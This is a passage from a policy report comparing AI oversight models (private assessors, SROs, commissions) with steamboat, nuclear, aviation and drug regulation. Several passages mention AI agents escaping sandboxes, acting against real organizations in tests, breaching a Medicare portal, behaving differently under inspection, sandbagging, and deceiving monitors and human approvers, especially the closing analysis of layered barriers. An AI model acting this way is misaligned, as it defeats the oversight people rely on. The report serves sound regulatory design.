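### Private assessors and public decisions

The independent verification organizations (IVOs) that the FRONTIER Act would license have a smaller role than an SRO. They would report their findings, and government would decide what to do. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed an ambitious form of private regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Under their proposal, government would set the outcome it wanted and license several private regulators. Each developer would have to hire one, and a regulator whose clients missed the target would lose its license.

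Competition among private regulators could bring in specialists quickly and encourage better tests. But private regulation works best when government can see the outcome. If the goal were fewer car accidents, officials could count them every year and identify a lax regulator. Catastrophes are too rare for that kind of check, so a careless regulator might look successful for ten years before failing to prevent one.

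In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) also favors private assessors, but would give them a common standard. Companies already have elaborate internal reviews. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He argues that these reviews lack a written standard and outsiders who verify that companies follow it.

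His model is the international board for accounting standards. It began in 1973 as a body run by the accounting profession. In 2001 it became a separate board, whose full-time members gave up their firm affiliations and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over who sits on it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

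This is a promising way to write standards, but accounting also shows how inspections can fail. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large fees from it. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors. An AI standard would probably need a similar body to oversee its assessors.

### The credit-rating problem

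Credit-rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, are a closer warning. They estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the issuers, who wanted to sell the debt, began to pay instead. Regulators also wrote ratings into their rules, so a high rating gave a bond legal advantages even if investors doubted the rating.

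Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and asked credit rating agencies to rate them. A bank could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and pay only the one it chose, so a strict agency risked losing the business. The official inquiry into the financial crisis reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor rating models were part of the problem, but the way agencies were paid also gave them little reason to look hard for errors.

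Competition between agencies may have made this worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business from the two leaders, corporate bond ratings rose and became less useful for predicting default. Daniel King's hope that competition would reward the best IVOs therefore depends on who chooses the IVO. Investors want accurate ratings, but a developer with a product to release has a reason to prefer a lenient assessor.

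An IVO could depend on its clients even more heavily. If three IVOs each assessed two of six developers, losing one client would cost an IVO half its income. The FRONTIER Act would create this incentive to please clients by letting the largest developers hire their own IVOs. A government license reduces the danger because an IVO that approved everything could lose it, but officials would first have to discover that an assessment was wrong.

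### Who should choose the assessor?

Government could choose the assessor instead. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board assign a credit rating agency to each new complex security. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

Better evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors partly for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those hired by the plants to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the plants they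 audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. A measurement of smoke is also much easier to repeat than an estimate of whether a model will deceive its developer. But a commission could use the same method for many AI tests. It could collect the fees from developers, assign an assessor to each one, rotate assignments every few years, and have its own engineers repeat a sample of the work. Every assessor would need staff who could learn several developers' systems, which would cost more than specializing in one. Rotation would also spread confidential information more widely, so each assessor would need strict rules about moving staff between clients.

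Nguyen and colleagues would go further and separate the funding too. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, but public-interest institutions such as the RAND Corporation would do the evaluations. Companies would also commit funding and access to their models, including internal ones, for several years at a time, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

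This would remove much of the incentive that corrupted the ratings. But a small group of assessors might still share companies' assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related problem on FINRA's board, "composition drift," in which public members can acquire conflicts of interest that gradually shift the board's priorities.

### Comparing the three systems

| | Commission | SRO | IVO system |
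|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast orders, slow general rules | Probably faster rules, but the supervisor must approve them | Assessors can change tests quickly; government must still act on the results |
| Expertise | Needs higher federal pay and a steady supply of recruits | Industry pay and borrowed engineers | Could draw on several specialist groups, but few exist |
| Independence from industry | Moderate | Weak unless outsiders control the board | Weak if developers choose assessors, better if government assigns them |
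| Independence from the president | Weak | Moderate, because the president controls only the supervisor | Moderate for findings, weak for decisions |
| Public legitimacy | Strongest, because it makes rules openly under a statute | Weakest, because regulated companies help govern it | Depends on who sets the standard |

The main risk of a commission is that one institution would hold power over the rules, the tests and the penalties, so a company or president that gained control of it could influence all three. Open comments, court review and a paid public advocate would make that influence harder to hide, and outside assessors would make it harder to suppress a finding.

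Defenders of an SRO can say it would recruit better engineers and write rules faster. If Congress refused to pay for a competent commission, as Thomas expects, a supervised private body would be better than the Accord. But the companies would help write rules that bind their smaller rivals. Nguyen and colleagues point out that allies in London or Tokyo might also distrust a standard that American companies had paid for. An independent majority would help, but NASD's experience suggests that the supervisor also needs enough expertise to notice when the private body is failing. The government would therefore have to hire many of the same engineers anyway.

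An IVO system needs fewer public engineers, since assessors would do most of the detailed work. However, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent private market for such work doesn't exist yet. Government would therefore have to do the first assessments itself and gradually transfer the work to approved private groups. By doing the first assessments, the commission's engineers would learn what a thorough assessment involves before they had to judge anyone else's, and they could take the work back if an assessor failed.

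## What do the regulators of aviation, nuclear power and medicines show?

American steamboat owners once paid for their own safety inspections, much as the largest AI developers would pay their assessors under the FRONTIER Act. Under an 1838 law, local judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay for the work was a $5 fee from the owner. In 1852 Congress put specialist inspectors on the public payroll and let them write rules, and boiler explosions soon killed far fewer people.

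The agencies that regulate nuclear power, aircraft and medicines have much longer records, including some serious failures. Of the three, only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has several voting members. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the FDA each have a single head, so their records are better evidence about expert regulation in general than about commissions.

### The steamboat law of 1852

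The 1838 law had also relied on lawsuits, with courts told to presume that the owner had been negligent if a boiler exploded. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, could detect no effect of this law on explosions. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages, a problem that Shavell later analyzed.

The 1852 law created a board of nine supervising inspectors appointed by the president. The board wrote national rules, while local inspectors tested boilers and licensed engineers and pilots. Once a year an inspector filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working level. A weak boiler would leak or crack during the test, with little danger to anyone, instead of exploding later under steam.

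The board used its powers quickly, according to Mashaw (2008). It set pressure limits according to a boiler's diameter and told pilots to sound a signal at least every two minutes in fog. By March 1853 the Cincinnati inspectors had suspended the licenses of pilots who collided after failing to signal.

Langlois and colleagues estimated both the traffic on the western rivers and the rate of deaths from boiler explosions. Multiplying the two gives these totals:

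| Period | Deaths from explosions | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1848–1852 | 899 | 106 |
| 1853–1857 | 232 | 19 |
| 1858–1860 (three years) | 346 | 42 |

A comparison from the time, which counted all deaths on those rivers, shows a fall from 1,571 in five years to 315. Mashaw warns that the first number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the first number would still leave a drop of 60 percent.

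The law wasn't the only cause. Explosions per mile had been falling since the 1820s. In the years before 1852, many boats had acquired better gauges, and pumps that kept water flowing to the boilers while docked, when most explosions happened. The government had also printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers burst in 1849. When Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward, the actual explosion rate was 77 percent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 percent below it in 1860. The law probably saved many lives by speeding up improvements that boat builders would partly have made anyway. It didn't prevent the worst disaster, the explosion of the *Sultana* in 1865, which killed more than 1,500 people, according to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

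The inspectors achieved this without a settled theory of why boilers exploded. Some engineers still believed that water inside a boiler could break down into explosive gas. The inspectors' success is encouraging for AI, where the science is also incomplete, but they had a simple test that made a bad boiler fail safely. The nearest AI equivalent, letting an agent attack a simulated network, endangered real organizations in AISI's accident of July 2026. An AI system, unlike a boiler, may also recognize an inspection and behave differently.

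Politics affected the inspectors from the beginning. An engineer complained in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that a new administration had replaced good inspectors with ignorant ones. He had heard that in two districts the new supervisor couldn't stop a steamboat's engines "to save their lives".

### How the NRC licenses a reactor

A company that wants to build a reactor sends the NRC a safety analysis report, which describes the design, the site and what would happen in various accidents. The staff check it against the regulations and publish their own evaluation. An independent committee of reactor specialists also advises the commissioners. Before the NRC grants a construction permit, a board of one lawyer and two technical experts holds a public hearing. The company later needs an operating license, based on the final design.

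The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* also describes a combined license, which the NRC introduced in 1989 to cover both stages. Even with that license, the reactor can't operate until it has passed a list of inspections and tests.

Much of the analysis consists of estimating how likely an accident is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if a fire has burned the cables to both pumps once in 10,000 attempts, the cooling fails about 100 times as often as that. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of several safety systems at once, and the NRC tightened its fire rules.

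Engineers can estimate from long experience how often a pump will fail, but nobody has a comparable failure rate for a model that might deceive its developer.

### The NRC's safety record

As far as researchers can tell, radiation from a commercial American reactor has never killed a member of the public. The worst accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, released little radiation, and later studies found no clear health effects among people nearby.

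President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found that a similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Nobody had given other plants a clear warning about that near miss. OpenAI's unheeded warnings before the Hugging Face attack followed much the same pattern.

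But the Kemeny commission also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, because it thought nobody was clearly in charge. Carter kept the five commissioners and gave the chairman more authority.

In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC had inspectors stationed at the plant throughout, so putting inspectors inside an AI company wouldn't be enough if their superiors were reluctant to interrupt its business.

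### Cost, delay and the recent reforms

The United States built far fewer reactors after the 1970s. The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) counts 133 completed reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978. Only two reactors begun since then have started operating, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which blames the NRC's aversion to risk.

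It's hard to say how much of this is the regulator's fault. During the 1970s and 1980s, new safety rules sometimes forced companies to rebuild finished parts of a plant. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* notes that some of those rules responded to real accidents and that nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost. IFP cites an estimate that 72 percent of the cost increase at plants built between 1976 and 1988 came from indirect costs, such as engineers and managers, and attributes much of this to regulation. But MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* reports that the researchers behind that estimate thought safety rules explained only part of the extra cost.

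The two new reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, support the more cautious view. The NRC took about four years to license them, but construction lasted until 2024 and cost more than $30 billion.

Too much caution also harms people. Utilities that didn't build reactors often burned coal. Henneman and colleagues (2023) attributed about 460,000 American deaths between 1999 and 2020 to particle pollution from coal plants. An AI commission that delayed a useful model could likewise cause harm that nobody would trace to it.

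In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to speed up reviews, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The president went further in a May 2025 executive order, demanding a licensing decision within 18 months and a complete revision of the regulations. The commissioners still had legal protection against removal at that time, a year before *Slaughter*.

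In March 2026 the NRC issued its first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989 (NRC, 2026). The standards it supplements date from 1956 and assume that ordinary water cools the reactor, so companies with other designs had to request exemptions. The new framework also relies more on estimates of accident probabilities (Campbell, *What Part 53 Previews For Future Rulemakings*, 2026). Nuclear Engineering International reported that officials hope the framework will halve the cost of an application.

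The NRC (2026) reports that by May it had finished 5 of 27 planned rules and issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. In November it published a rule that speeds up contested hearings and sets deadlines for deciding them.

The agency was losing staff at the same time. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that it had lost its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Serious accidents are so rare that it is too early to tell whether the reforms have made reactors less safe. But an understaffed regulator with a short deadline has a reason to approve what it hasn't fully understood.

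### How the FAA certifies aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA for each new design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which requirements apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one, by calculation, ground test or flight test. The FAA then reviews the results and approves the design. It separately approves the factory and each aircraft, and it can later order repairs or ground the whole fleet.

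*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, takes this process as its model and credits it with remarkable results. By its count, American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. (In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people, but the cause was not a fault in the aircraft's design.)

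Under the proposal, a developer would need permission to train any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After passing, the developer would receive a certificate stating how it could use the model.

This plan has the advantage of starting before training, so it covers even a model that never goes on sale. But aircraft engineers have had a century of flights to learn what belongs on the list. *Certified Safe* identifies writing a complete list and finding a reliable experiment for each item as two of the main obstacles.

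### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA does only a small part of the checking itself. For decades it has let manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf, and in 2004 GAO found that such outside delegates did more than 90 percent of certification work. Manufacturers have many more engineers than the FAA, and those engineers know the designs better. Using public staff to check everything would be expensive and slow. A 2005 rule also let companies such as Boeing choose and manage these employees themselves.

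In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down.

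A panel of aviation authorities from the United States and nine other jurisdictions reported in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about the MCAS software to assess Boeing's work independently. MCAS was originally meant to activate only in rare high-speed maneuvers. Boeing later made it more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but the FAA's engineers never got complete information about the change.

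Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, but in a simulator test one of its own test pilots needed more than ten. In 2020 the House transportation committee found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of this result and hadn't told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the respondents who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

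Another official inquiry, by a committee the transportation secretary appointed, defended delegation as effective and appropriate. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because delegation can work if the regulator learns about important changes and the people doing the checks can safely report problems. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who do the checks and banned companies from interfering with them.

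The FAA also hesitated to use its emergency power. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and others had already done so.

An AI commission would face similar problems if it relied on developers' own staff or on assessors they hired. Developers modify their models more often than Boeing modifies an airliner, so the commission would need to hear about any change in what a model can do or which other systems it can access.

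### How the FDA approves medicines

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking its flavor, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* points out that under that law the FDA had only 60 days to object and couldn't demand proof that a drug worked. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries, Congress also required proof of effectiveness.

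A drug company has to supply the evidence that its drug is safe and effective. It normally tests the drug on a few dozen people to find a safe dose, then on a few hundred patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands, whom it compares with patients taking a placebo or an existing treatment. If the results are unclear, the drug stays off the market. Safety cases would similarly require AI developers to supply the evidence that their systems are safe.

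Even a large trial can miss a rare effect. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 would suffer it. The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. A model that behaved well in 3,000 test runs could still misbehave in almost 1 run in 1,000, or nearly 1,000 times a day if customers ran it a million times daily. These estimates also assume that the tests resemble ordinary use.

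### Harmful drugs approved, useful drugs delayed

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Lancet* that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The opposite mistake is to keep out a good drug, and the patients this harms rarely know it. Peltzman (1973) tried to measure this harm in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The number of new drugs fell from about 41 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year afterward. He found little sign that the drugs kept out were mainly useless, and estimated that the law's net effect on patients was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

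Other things had changed too, such as the supply of promising discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law caused part of the decline, but that Peltzman's before-and-after comparison exaggerated its effect.

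In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in exchange for review deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Patients lost at most 56,000 years to drugs approved under this system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. The extra reviewers therefore seem to have been worth the money.

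The deadlines are harder to defend. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed their data, but the result is still a reason for caution about the NRC's 18-month limit, and about any AI law that lets a company release its model if the evaluator misses a deadline.

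The fees also give companies some influence. According to the AI Now Institute, fees funded about 65 percent of the FDA's work by one 2022 estimate, and the agency negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use them. An AI commission could avoid this influence if Congress fixed its levy in the statute.

### What made the subject matter suitable

Expert regulators have done best where the technology was fairly stable, officials could measure the hazards, small failures were common enough to learn from, violations were easy to see, and companies could withdraw a bad product. Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions.

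| Feature | In older industries | Frontier AI | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Water still cools every commercial American power reactor, as the rules of 1956 assumed | Poor | The best score on a very hard mathematics test rose from about 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months |
| Measurable hazards | Boiler pressure, pump failures and side effects in trials | Fair for hacking, poor for deception | AISI can count how often a model attacks forbidden targets, but no reliable test shows whether a model is underperforming on purpose |
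| Frequent small failures | Near misses in the air and minor faults at reactors | Fair for escapes, poor for biological weapons | In 10 of AISI's 122 test runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations; biological attacks offer no such series of small failures |
| Visible violations | A crash, or an unapproved drug in a pharmacy | Poor | OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal |
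| A product the company can withdraw | Airlines parked the 737 MAX, and Vioxx left the market | Good for models on the company's own servers | Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for every customer after the government's order |

Regulators can improve some of these features. Crashes became easier to explain partly because regulators required airliners to carry flight recorders, and mandatory logs could make AI incidents easier to explain too. An AI commission can't stop the technology from changing, but it can avoid the NRC's mistake of tying its main rules to one reactor design.

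The list is weakened by being drawn mostly from successes. An industry can have most of these features and still be badly regulated, and the NRC's low death toll partly reflects how few reactors were built. The steamboat inspectors also succeeded despite poor science. But AI scores worst on stability and visibility, which a regulator relies on to write lasting rules and catch companies that break them.

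### What made enforcement practical

| Feature | In older industries | Frontier AI | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners | Good | Five to ten American firms can afford to build the most capable models |
| Physical sites | Reactors and aircraft factories are hard to hide or move | Good for training, poor for copies | *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a leading model above $100 million in 2024, which takes large facilities, but a thief needs only a copy of the weights |
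| Recall after distribution | In 1937 the FDA recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine | Poor for published or stolen weights | Neither the developer nor the government can delete copies on other people's computers |
| Control over foreign supply | The FDA can tell border officials to detain suspect drugs | Poor for downloads | On AISI's cyber tests, two open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, and users can download such models from abroad |

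A commission could supervise the leading American developers more easily than the FDA supervises thousands of drug and food companies. It would lose most of that advantage once a dangerous model's weights were public.

### Which comparison fits which AI risk

Nuclear regulation is the best guide to protecting model weights. At least every three years, the NRC has a trained team stage a mock attack on each plant to test its guards. An AI commission could hire hackers to try to steal a harmless decoy file from each developer, then require repairs if they succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the developer might not notice, whereas stolen nuclear material is missing afterward.

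The FDA is a more useful example for thinking about misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. Under FDA-style rules, a company would have to show before release that its safeguards worked, and the commission could approve a model for only some users. The FDA restricted thalidomide in this way in 1998, when it approved the drug for a complication of leprosy under a program that limits who can prescribe and receive it and requires measures to prevent pregnancy. Anthropic similarly gave Mythos 5 only to selected cybersecurity partners.

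But attackers look for ways around a model's safeguards, while patients don't look for ways to make a medicine more harmful. Delaying a model's approval would also keep it from people who could use it to strengthen their defenses, and the delay might gain only a few months before open-weight models caught up.

Of the three industries, aviation offers the most useful lessons about loss of control. MCAS was simple software with no aims of its own, but it acted without the pilots' command, and its developer had expanded its powers without fully reassessing the danger. Aviation also has good ways to learn from small failures. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system that gives some protection from penalties to pilots who report their own mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but has no power to regulate, so it can criticize the FAA without having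 to defend earlier decisions of its own. Both arrangements would suit AI incidents like the escapes of 2026.

Incident reports would help much less with a model that deliberately hid its behavior, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. For that risk, a commission might borrow the nuclear practice of assuming that something will go wrong and placing several barriers around the hazard. At Three Mile Island, much of the reactor's core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radiation.

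A developer could likewise combine a sandbox, a separate monitor and a person who must approve outside connections. If each independently failed once in 100 attempts, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. But a model that can deceive the monitor might also deceive the person, just as one fire can disable both pumps. If the model deceived the person every time it escaped the sandbox and deceived the monitor, all three would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. The commission would have to test the barriers together, against the most capable model available, before it could trust the one-in-a-million figure.
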